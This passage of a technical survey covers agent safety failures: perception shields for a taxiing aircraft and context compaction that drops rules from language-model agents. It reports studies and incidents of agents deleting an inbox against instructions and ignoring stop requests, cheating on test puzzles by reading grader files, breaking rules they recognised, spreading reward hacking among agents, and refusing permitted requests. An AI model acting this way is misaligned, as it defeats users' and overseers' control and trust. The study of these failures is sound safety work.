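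They tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and λ values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for runs of up to 30 steps. They computed the probability of each outcome by putting the network's measured error rates into a mathematical model of the plane, without driving the robot through the runs. They did this for a controller that picked the worst permitted action, one that picked at random, and one that picked the safest.

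Higher coverage made failures less likely but stuck states more likely, because fewer actions are safe in every state of a larger set. A lower λ also led to more stuck states. At 95% coverage, the plane seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that trusted the network's single best estimate. At higher coverage, it completed fewer because it got stuck so often.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, later simulated 200 runs of 20 steps with the same conformal shield and a trained controller. At 99.5% coverage, 171 runs got stuck. Of the other 29, 25 failed and four finished. The shield prevented failures mainly by stopping the plane, which is useful only if the plane can stop safely. At 95% coverage, no runs got stuck, but 150 failed.

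### How the shield undermines its own calibration

Scarbro and colleagues did not prove that the conformal shield is safe. They left two guarantees for future work. The first is that, at each step, a permitted action has a risk of at most λ with a probability at least equal to the coverage. Even this would assume perfect perception from the next step onwards. The second is a bound for a whole run, like the one for perfect perception.

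The guarantee for a single step would follow easily if the images in operation came from the same distribution as the calibration images. But the shield changes the plane's actions, and therefore where it goes and what its camera records. Coverage is an average over states, so it depends on how often the plane is in each one. Suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centre line and 75% of the time near the edges. If one calibration image in six comes from near an edge, average coverage is 95%. If the shielded plane spends half its time near the edges, coverage falls to 87%. A shield that keeps the plane near the centre would raise coverage, but the calibration data alone isn't enough to tell which will happen.

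Scarbro and colleagues suggest that collecting new images with the shielded plane and recalibrating might help. However, recalibrating changes the predicted sets, which changes the permitted actions and therefore the states the plane visits. Nobody has shown that this process converges when repeated.

Another way to address this feedback problem is to give more weight to calibration examples that the new controller is more likely to encounter, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are hard to compute in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead bounds how much one controller update can shift the data, and calibrates for the worst shift within that bound. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes enlarging the prediction sets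 enough to cover a shift of limited size. These methods preserve coverage only if the designer estimates the size of the shift correctly.

Coverage has two further limits, even if the data never shifts. First, it applies to one image at a time. If misses are independent, the probability that all 30 sets in a run contain the true state is only 21% at 95% coverage, and 86% at 99.5%. Second, coverage is averaged over all images, including those for which the shield blocks every action. At 99.5% coverage, about five sets in 1,000 miss the true state. If the shield blocks every action on 900 of those 1,000 images, all five misses could be among the 100 on which the plane acts, a miss rate of 5%.

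### Carrying a set of beliefs forward

Scarbro and Mangal's own shield is designed to keep working when the mix of states changes. For each true state, they estimate how often the network gives each output, such as how often it outputs "left edge" when the plane is in the centre. This rate doesn't depend on how often the plane is in the centre, so a change in the plane's route doesn't affect it.

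The designer estimates how often the network gives each output in each state from a limited number of labelled images, so each estimated rate needs a confidence interval. If the network is right on 90 of 100 images of some state, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 82% to 95%. With 16 states and 16 possible outputs, there are 256 such rates. To be 95% confident that all 256 intervals contain their true rates, the designer can allow each interval only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong, which makes the intervals much wider.

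The shield also keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the plane might be in. After every action, it updates the belief by computing where the action would take the plane from each state, then giving more weight to states that are likely to produce the network's latest output. Because the error rates are intervals, the update produces a set of beliefs, which the shield carries forward to the next step.

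The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield encloses it in a simpler set, defined by the lowest and highest probability of each state. This larger set may include impossible beliefs. As a result, the shield sometimes blocks an action it could have permitted, but it never permits one that the exact set would rule out.

For each action, the shield adds up the probabilities of the states in which the original shield, which assumes the true state is known, would permit it. It uses the belief in the set that gives the lowest total and permits the action if that total is at least a threshold β.

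Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that never change. The shield starts with a probability of state 1 somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. If b is the old probability of state 1, and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the output in the two states, the new probability of state 1 is:

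b × w₁ / (b × w₁ + (1 − b) × w₂)

It is lowest when b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4:

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 7/13, or about 0.54

It is highest when b = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2:

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 27/31, or about 0.87

If an action is safe only in state 1, the interval shield with β = 0.6 blocks it, because the probability of state 1 could be as low as 0.54. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would calculate a single probability of 0.73 and permit the action. If the network gives the same output again, the lowest possible probability rises to 0.67, and the interval shield permits the action too. The conformal shield can't build up evidence this way because it uses only the latest image.

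The guarantee for a whole run is similar in form to the bound for perfect perception. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, a plane that starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (β × γ)ⁿ, where γ is the lowest probability that an action the original shield permits will keep the plane in the safe set for one more step. Even with γ = 1, as in the experiments, a β of 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. At that setting, 66% of simulated taxiing runs avoided failure. A designer could therefore rely on the guarantee only for short runs or when β is very close to 1.

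The guarantee also depends on the intervals containing the true error rates during operation. The intervals allow for chance variation in a limited sample, but fog could push the error rates outside them. Errors that persist from one image to the next are another problem, because the shield may count a repeated mistake as new evidence. The proof covers error rates that vary from step to step only while they stay within the intervals, and after a first mistake the chance of a second may be far higher than the intervals allow.

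### Tracking only what is possible

Some earlier shields for uncertain states don't use probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. This list is called the support of the belief. The shield permits an action only if, whichever list results, the agent still has a way to avoid all bad states with certainty.

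This requires much less knowledge than the interval method, because the designer has to know which transitions and observations are possible but not how likely they are. If the rule is only to avoid bad states, the model can include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. The shield guarantees that the agent never reaches a bad state, however long it runs, provided it starts from a list of possible states for which this is achievable.

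A shield that only enforces a rule about what to avoid can still run out of permitted actions. Carr and colleagues therefore add a goal that the agent must always be able to reach, which keeps it away from dead ends. They also gave a learning agent the list of possible states without a shield. This helped somewhat, but the agent still made unsafe choices because the list describes where it might be, not what its actions will lead to.

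This method is hard to use with neural networks because they can occasionally mistake almost any state for almost any other. The list of possible states then includes extremely unlikely ones, and the shield treats a state with a 0.01% probability the same as one with a 49% probability. The number of possible lists can also grow very quickly with the number of states, and 16 states already allow 65,535 lists. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable by combining smaller shields that limit the length of the list.

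### Results on four test problems

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks. TaxiNet is a version of the taxiing problem that uses error rates from a real vision system. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid while avoiding certain cells, and its sensors give only three outputs for 50 states. In CartPole, which has 82 states and 82 outputs, a cart must balance a pole. In Refuel, which has 344 states and 29 outputs, a vehicle on a grid must avoid both collisions and running out of fuel, but it can't directly observe whether it has crashed or has any fuel left.

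The same type of trained controller proposed the actions in every task. When a shield blocked one, the system picked a permitted action at random. The comparison included the interval and support-based shields, a shield that keeps a single belief based on best estimates of the error rates, a shield that considers only the latest output, and a less computationally demanding version of the interval shield that tracks a sample of 500 beliefs. For each shield, the table gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck, at the setting with the fewest failures.

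| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Impractical | Impractical |
| Sample of beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest output only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Impractical |

On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the interval shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield, but more of its runs got stuck. The shields with even fewer failures blocked nearly everything. On TaxiNet, the support-based shield could not guarantee safety from any starting point, so its proof did not apply. On CartPole, each output almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield made little difference.

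The advantage of the interval shield is modest and somewhat uncertain. With 200 runs, a measured failure rate of 25.5% is consistent with a true rate from 20% to 32%, and Scarbro and Mangal chose the best of nine thresholds for each shield. In another set of TaxiNet runs, with error rates chosen to cause as many failures as possible, the interval shield at its best setting failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield at its best setting failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%. Most designers would probably prefer the single-belief shield in that case, unless failing was far worse than getting stuck.

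The ranking also changes if the aim is to complete as many runs as possible. On TaxiNet, the single-belief shield completed 63% of runs at its best setting for this aim, compared with 53% for the interval shield. On Refuel, the shield that used only the latest output completed 97% of runs, far more than any other, and failed in the remaining 3%.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields directly with the conformal one, using the images from the 2025 taxiing study:

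| Shield and setting | Failed | Stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval, β = 0.9 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The interval shield is a compromise between the two conformal settings, probably because it uses the history of outputs and distinguishes likely states from unlikely ones. But the comparison assumed that the calibration data still matched operating conditions, so it didn't test the main reason for preferring intervals, which is that they should remain more reliable when the shield changes the plane's route. None of these results would be acceptable for a real aircraft. A shield can't recover information that the images and the network didn't supply, and Scarbro and Mangal suggest that much of the remaining failure rate on TaxiNet comes from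 the vision system.

Computing time also limits these shields. One check on TaxiNet took an average of 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with the sample of beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the interval shield. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers about 1.2 m in 83 milliseconds. The interval shield has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each bound on each state's probability. TaxiNet has only 16 states, and the interval shield was already impractical for CartPole's 82. A real driving problem, divided finely enough to be useful, could have millions. The sampled version ran on all four tasks, but it may miss the least favourable belief, so it lacks the interval shield's guarantee.

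### Shields for late observations

An agent can also be uncertain about its state because its information is old. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), summarised in *Towards Responsible AI*, presents a shield for such cases. The shield starts from the last state the agent observed and the actions it has taken since. It permits a new action only if the agent can stay safe whatever other people and vehicles have done in the meantime. In one test, a pedestrian can move 1 m in each half-second step, so after a delay of three steps the pedestrian may be up to 3 m from the observed position.

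In a driving simulator with a deliberately reckless driver, the shield braked earlier and for longer when delays were longer. The car avoided collisions in every scenario tested with another car at a junction. In the pedestrian scenario, the shield occasionally had no action it could permit because the model divides distance and speed into coarse steps, but the car never broke the safety rule.

Tolerating longer delays reduces the agent's performance and makes the shield take longer to compute. In a separate test, a robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it. It collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps with no delay, but only 26.8 with a delay of three steps, because the shield kept it further from where it had last observed the child. Computing the shield for the junction took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. Unlike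 the interval shield, this one does the heavy computation before the agent starts work, so slow computation doesn't add to the delay. It needs a reliable upper limit on the delay, because its guarantee doesn't cover observations that arrive later.

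## Decision failures

In a decision failure, the agent understands its situation but chooses an action that its safety policy should have ruled out. Suppose the car from the earlier example correctly measures the 21.6 m to the obstacle and recognises that it is stationary, but delays braking for one second. At 15 m/s, the delay adds 15 m to the car's stopping distance, bringing it to 36.6 m. The car travels 22.5 m during the extra second and the half-second reaction time, so it hits the obstacle at its full 15 m/s before braking begins.

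The car could make this mistake for three reasons. The stopping rule may play no part in the decision, for instance because another system has switched it off, as Uber's software did with Volvo's emergency braking at Tempe. Other penalties may outweigh the rule. If a planner assigns a penalty of 10 points for each metre of missing stopping distance and 200 points for braking hard, it will wait one second when waiting adds only 150 points. Or the car may apply a rule in a situation the rule wasn't designed for. Uber designed its one-second hold on braking for false alarms, but at Tempe the system applied it to a real emergency.

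The right repair depends on why the decision failed. Repeating a rule does little if the agent already has it and breaks it anyway, and enforcing a rule more strictly makes things worse if the rule is wrong for the situation.

### How a rule drops out of the decision state

A language-model agent's rules are often just sentences somewhere in a long history of messages and tool results. The model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so a program has to choose what the model gets. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, writes this as:

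a = M(E(H))

H is the full history. The assembler E selects, cuts, summarises and reorders it to produce the decision state, E(H), and the model M chooses the action a from E(H). A rule can therefore be in H, where an engineer reading the logs will find it, but missing from E(H).

The space for history is smaller than the advertised window. If a model has a window of 128,000 tokens, the system text, tool descriptions and current request might take up 18,000, and the program might reserve 10,000 for the model's answer. That leaves 100,000, or 99,500 if the rules take up 500. Santos-Grueiro measures the pressure on this remaining space as ρ, the number of candidate tokens divided by the number that fit. With 150,000 tokens of messages and tool results, ρ is about 1.5, and the assembler has to discard or condense about a third of them.

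Santos-Grueiro requires this process to maintain policy-carriage integrity, which means that every trusted rule that could apply to the next action must reach the decision state, still forbid everything it originally forbade, and still refer to the right people, objects and conditions. Because the model has not yet chosen an action, the assembler must include the rules for every action the available tools make possible.

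A rule can fail to arrive intact in three ways. Take an agent that maintains software and must not delete release files unless a certain check has succeeded:

| Failure | What happens to the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | It is no longer in the decision state | The assembler cuts the oldest messages, including the one with the rule |
| Weakening | It survives in a form that permits something it used to forbid | A summary tells the agent to clean up files "when appropriate" |
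| Misbinding | Its wording survives but now refers to the wrong thing | The rule protects "this repository", and the agent has since moved to another one |

A summary can also make a rule stricter than the original. Santos-Grueiro counts that separately, as a loss of usefulness.

To test how easily rules disappear, Santos-Grueiro took 1,672 snapshots from customer-service agents built with the AutoGen framework and 324 from programming agents built with OpenHands. The study placed a rule either in a protected part of the context or in an early, ordinary message, and then calculated from token counts whether the rule would survive at different pressures. These are the percentages of snapshots in which it did:

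| How the framework handles history | Where the rule was | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Early message | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the start and end | Early message | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | Early message | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | Early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |
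| OpenHands, summary | Early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the OpenHands summary failed, it weakened the rule, whereas the other failing configurations lost it. Two further configurations kept the rule at every pressure level, but only by exceeding the budget, which would not be possible with a real model.

The replay shows that a rule's location can determine whether an agent keeps it, but not how often agents lose rules in practice, because Santos-Grueiro raised the pressure artificially. In the original records, ρ never exceeded 0.044 for AutoGen or 0.113 for OpenHands, so nothing came close to overflowing.

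### Whether a lost rule leads to a violation

An agent without a rule may still behave well. Santos-Grueiro tested this in 90 runs with five models, using requests that did not ask for the forbidden action. No run produced an unsafe proposal. The agents completed the task safely in 60 runs, refused needlessly in nine and gave unusable output in 21.

The absence of violations in 90 runs shows that a missing rule need not cause a violation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs. If agents without the rule broke it 10% of the time, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing no violations in 20 runs. The tool descriptions also contained indirect hints about the rule in every run, so the agents always had some information about it.

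A lost rule appears to have caused harm in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's inbox. In the post that Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that her inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", which replaces older messages in the agent's conversation with a summary, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing and then telling it to stop three times in three minutes. The agent kept running commands, one with the comment "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it".

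The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. It is plausible but incomplete. Her messages telling the agent to stop were only minutes old, so the loss of an older instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on. The messages may not have reached the model while its commands were running, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

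Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They asked it to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to resume. The agent deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

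The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost (37%) and 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). The comparison with the period before the summary is less well controlled, because the agent had not yet received the message telling it to continue.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolates the cause better, with a larger set of tests. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that broke the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. With the rule in view, no model ever broke it. After one round of summarising, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. For five of the models, Chen also checked whether the summary still contained the rule, including in episodes where planted text had influenced the summary. These models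 never broke the rule when the summary contained it, but did so in 38% of episodes when it was missing. Chen then edited GLM-5.1's summaries directly. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it, and never when Chen restored it.

These results are compatible with Santos-Grueiro's zero, because Chen's users asked outright for the forbidden action. Their requests were also harmless apart from the rule. A model cannot infer from a purchase of over $100 that this particular company forbids it. Summarising raised violations of such company rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only six. Models mostly follow those norms without instructions. Losing a rule therefore seems to matter most when the task leads directly to the forbidden action and nothing else in the decision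 state gives the model a reason to avoid it.

Chen also found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make an agent less safe without changing the agent itself. Shortening the summary also increased violations. When the limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the share of episodes in which agents broke them rose from 7% to 28%.

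### What summaries leave out

Estimates of how many rules survive summarisation vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, an average of 17% survived. They stated each rule once, at the start of a 100,000-token history, and mostly used open models to summarise it. They built many of the histories by joining separate conversations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries kept 81% of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions. The 81% figure is probably closer to what programmers experience today.

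Even so, the summaries were more likely to drop the instructions that matter most for safety. They dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it was building by rereading its files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

The losses also accumulate, because each new summary builds on the last. Salle and colleagues gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per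 summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

For the two models with the largest context windows, scores on these tasks hardly changed with the number of summaries, so a developer who looked only at scores would have missed the loss of rules. But the missing rules don't explain why agents began to cheat, since the cheating started before the first summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause rules to be left out, because an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to write it into a summary.

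### Keeping rules in the decision state

The remedy for lost rules has four parts, which work in sequence before each decision:

1. The assembler reserves space for rules that messages and tool results cannot take.
2. It copies the exact wording of every applicable rule into that space from a store outside the conversation, so that no summary can alter it.
3. It checks that the complete set fits.
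4. If the set doesn't fit, the assembler refuses to proceed. It can then split the task, request more space or ask a person.

The first two parts add little overhead. Chen's version added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven models. Many frameworks already protect the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. When Chen put a rule there, summarising caused no extra violations. Summarising raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

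Rules that users mention in passing are harder to protect because they first have to be identified as rules. Wang and colleagues, who ran the inbox experiment, had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. Attaching it to the summary raised the agent's rate of compliant answers on two-option questions from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

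The check and the refusal matter when there are too many rules. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases of this kind:

| Method | Refused to proceed | Proceeded with rules missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the applicable rules, no check | 0 | 25 |
| The same, with some extra space | 0 | 20 |
| Repeat the applicable rules, with a check | 25 | 0 |
| Repeat every rule, with a check | 48 | 0 |

Extra space helped only a little. The check turned all 25 silent omissions into refusals. Repeating every rule, applicable or not, was just as safe, but the agent could never proceed, even in the 23 cases where the applicable rules would have fitted. Santos-Grueiro also describes a more elaborate design that records where each rule came from and what it refers to, but does not claim that it outperforms exact repetition with a check.

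Refusing to proceed is usually acceptable for an agent that tidies files, but less so for a moving machine, which has to switch to a safe fallback when it refuses.

An agent can break a rule even when the rule reaches its decision state. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule right after the summary in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so the restated rule would have conflicted with the agent's goal. Chen found that violations rose from zero to 17% when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled the protected rule.

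### When finishing the task outweighs the rule

Some agents break rules they were explicitly given because that is the easiest way to finish. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles, each requiring the model to find a hidden string. Many models looked up published solutions or read the string from the testing system's files. Kouremetis then told them to solve the puzzles legitimately, and in a third version listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Across the three versions, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

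That is a large improvement from a few sentences, but eight models still passed puzzles by cheating under the strictest wording. Some of the cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the testing system. Four models cheated more when told not to, though some of those increases may be due to chance because there was only one run per puzzle and version.

These agents can recognise the rule they are breaking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran similar tests and counted an action as cheating if it was outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own case as an acceptable exception. Repeating the rule would add nothing in either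 case. AISI regards the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because the model that reviewed the runs may have missed some instances.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table adds figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

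| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that rule-breaking under task pressure is avoidable in language models, and that choosing a different model can reduce it more than rewording a rule. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent that performed 1,000 tasks of this kind a day would cheat in about eight of them. The measure also covers more than rule-breaking, since an agent can undermine a goal without violating any written rule.

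Pressure can also come from people. In tests by Jia and colleagues, where a simulated user pushed for an unsafe action, a judging model labelled an average of 47.1% of episodes unsafe, and the figure exceeded 70% for several models. In most risk categories, agents behaved unsafely less often when they were told that actions outside normal operations were "rare and strictly prohibited" than when they were told that they were trusted to work independently. As with Kouremetis's prompts, firmer wording helped but did not solve the problem.

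### How one agent's cheating becomes another's permission

Other agents' work can also influence an agent's decision. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. Every agent's instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the fault.

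When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let them read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which marked each one as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The rule stayed the same throughout, but the rest of the decision state now contained evidence that the system accepted violations.

According to Vaid, an accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show agents a method that works. The experiments support both explanations. In one, agents copied a cheat 96% of the time when the record marked it as accepted, and 68% of the time when an added line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The label clearly mattered, but most agents copied the cheat even after the reversal. Permission could also be enough without an example to copy. When a single sentence told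 lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 without the sentence.

Detecting a violation is less useful if other agents can still see it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. A team that catches a violation should probably remove it from what other agents read instead of leaving it there with a label.

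Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that named the faulty test, the overall share reached only 12%.

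Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved a cheat. In a team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat they had seen was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Two warnings reduced cheating more than one. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

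The tendency to cheat mostly stayed within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The models did not change, which fits the idea that the effect comes from the text in the decision state. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore be an easy precaution.

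Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It never cheated on these tasks, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so a perfect record on one kind of task doesn't guarantee the same on another. Where a violation would be serious, designers need a check outside the model that can block the action.

### Rules that do not fit the situation

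Strict obedience can also be unsafe. A rule that a car must stop for any obstacle ahead is sensible on most roads, but on a level crossing it could leave the car standing on the railway tracks. In this case the car takes the rule into account and lets nothing override it, but the rule's author did not consider trains.

Software agents more often err by applying a rule to actions it doesn't cover. Chen tested this with permitted versions of forbidden requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or making a purchase below the spending limit. Agents refused 10% of these requests when the rule was in an ordinary part of the context, and 1% when the software repeated the rule separately after each summary, perhaps because they could then read exactly what it forbade. Users whose permitted requests are often refused may loosen the rule or switch it off.

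Part of the remedy is to write down when a rule applies. Santos-Grueiro recommends recording who the rule binds, which action and object it covers, under what condition, and what evidence would show that the condition holds. For example, "Do not delete release files" becomes a ban on deleting files from a named repository until a named check has succeeded. This also guards against misbinding, because the rule still refers to the same repository when the agent moves to another one. Written conditions can't help with situations nobody foresaw.

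For those, a partial response is often better than either full obedience or none. Uber's one-second hold offered only a choice between waiting and braking. Suppose the car in the stopping example instead brakes gently, at 3 m/s², while it spends a second checking whether the obstacle is real. It covers 13.5 m in that second and slows to 12 m/s, then can stop in another 9 m. Including the distance covered during the reaction time, it needs 30 m. That is 6.6 m less than if it had waited, and if the alarm is false, the passengers feel only a mild slowdown. An email agent that is unsure whether a rule covers a message can similarly save a draft for the user to send.

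## Action failures

In an action failure, the agent chooses a safe action a but executes a different action a′. A shield checks a, so it can approve a safe command and have no influence on what follows. In the stopping example, if worn brakes deliver only half their force, the car needs 35.6 m to stop. Even if it correctly commands full braking 21.6 m from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s.

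### Brakes, tyres and motors

Worn brakes are only one reason a machine may not fully carry out its commands. The table shows the distance the car would need to stop from 15 m/s under different conditions, with a reaction time of half a second in each case.

| Condition | Deceleration | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 8 m/s² | 21.6 m |
| The brakes take 0.4 s to build up to full force | Rises to 8 m/s² | 24.5 m |
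| The car is in a bend that uses 5 m/s² of its tyres' grip | 6.2 m/s² | 25.5 m |
| The engine is stuck and pushes the car forward at 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 29.1 m |
| The brakes work at half strength | 4 m/s² | 35.6 m |
| The road is icy | 1 m/s² | 120 m |

A car can't brake as hard in a bend as on a straight road, because its tyres have a limited amount of grip for turning and slowing combined. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total and turning uses 5, the car has √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2 m/s², left for braking. A shield that checks the steering and braking limits separately would approve combinations that the tyres can't deliver.

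A controller needs to correct for the delay between a command and its effect. If a command takes 0.2 s to reach a car's brakes, the controller should check it against the state the car will be in 0.2 s from now. It can predict that state using the commands already on their way. A controller that doesn't account for the delay may repeat a correction whose effect hasn't appeared yet, which can make a machine swing from side to side.

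Software can detect a weak actuator by comparing the deceleration it commanded with the deceleration it measured. This only works while the actuator is in use, so a car that has cruised for an hour has little recent data on its brakes. Braking gently as a test can reveal some faults. If the car requests 2 m/s² and gets 1 m/s², the brakes are probably at half strength. But on a wet road that allows at most 4 m/s², the same test would produce the full 2 m/s² and would not reveal the limit.

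The barrier function from the stopping example offers some protection because it starts braking at 51.6 m. If the brakes respond at once but deliver only half of every command, the car hits the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s, compared with 7.2 m/s for a simple shield that waits until 21.6 m and then commands full braking. The controller keeps increasing its braking command because the gap is closing too fast, but the command is still only about 6.5 m/s² at impact because the controller's formula does not account for the weakened brakes.

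### Input-to-state safety

*Input-to-State Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2019) shows how a designer can use a rough limit on the error in a machine's actions to work out how far outside its safe set the machine could go. Measurement-robust barriers allow for error in the estimated state rather than in the action.

As before, the rate of change of h is A + B × a, where B is how strongly the action affects h. The machine actually executes a + d, where the disturbance d is never larger than δ in either direction. If the controller's choice a meets the ordinary barrier condition, the disturbance can lower the rate of change by at most |B| × δ:

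rate of change of h ≥ −α × h − |B| × δ

Suppose |B| never exceeds some value B_max. If h falls below −B_max × δ / α, the right-hand side becomes positive, so h has to rise. A machine that starts in its safe set may therefore leave it, but h can fall no lower than this limit. Kolathaya and Ames call this property input-to-state safety. The limit is proportional to δ, so a small error in the action can take the machine only slightly outside the safe set.

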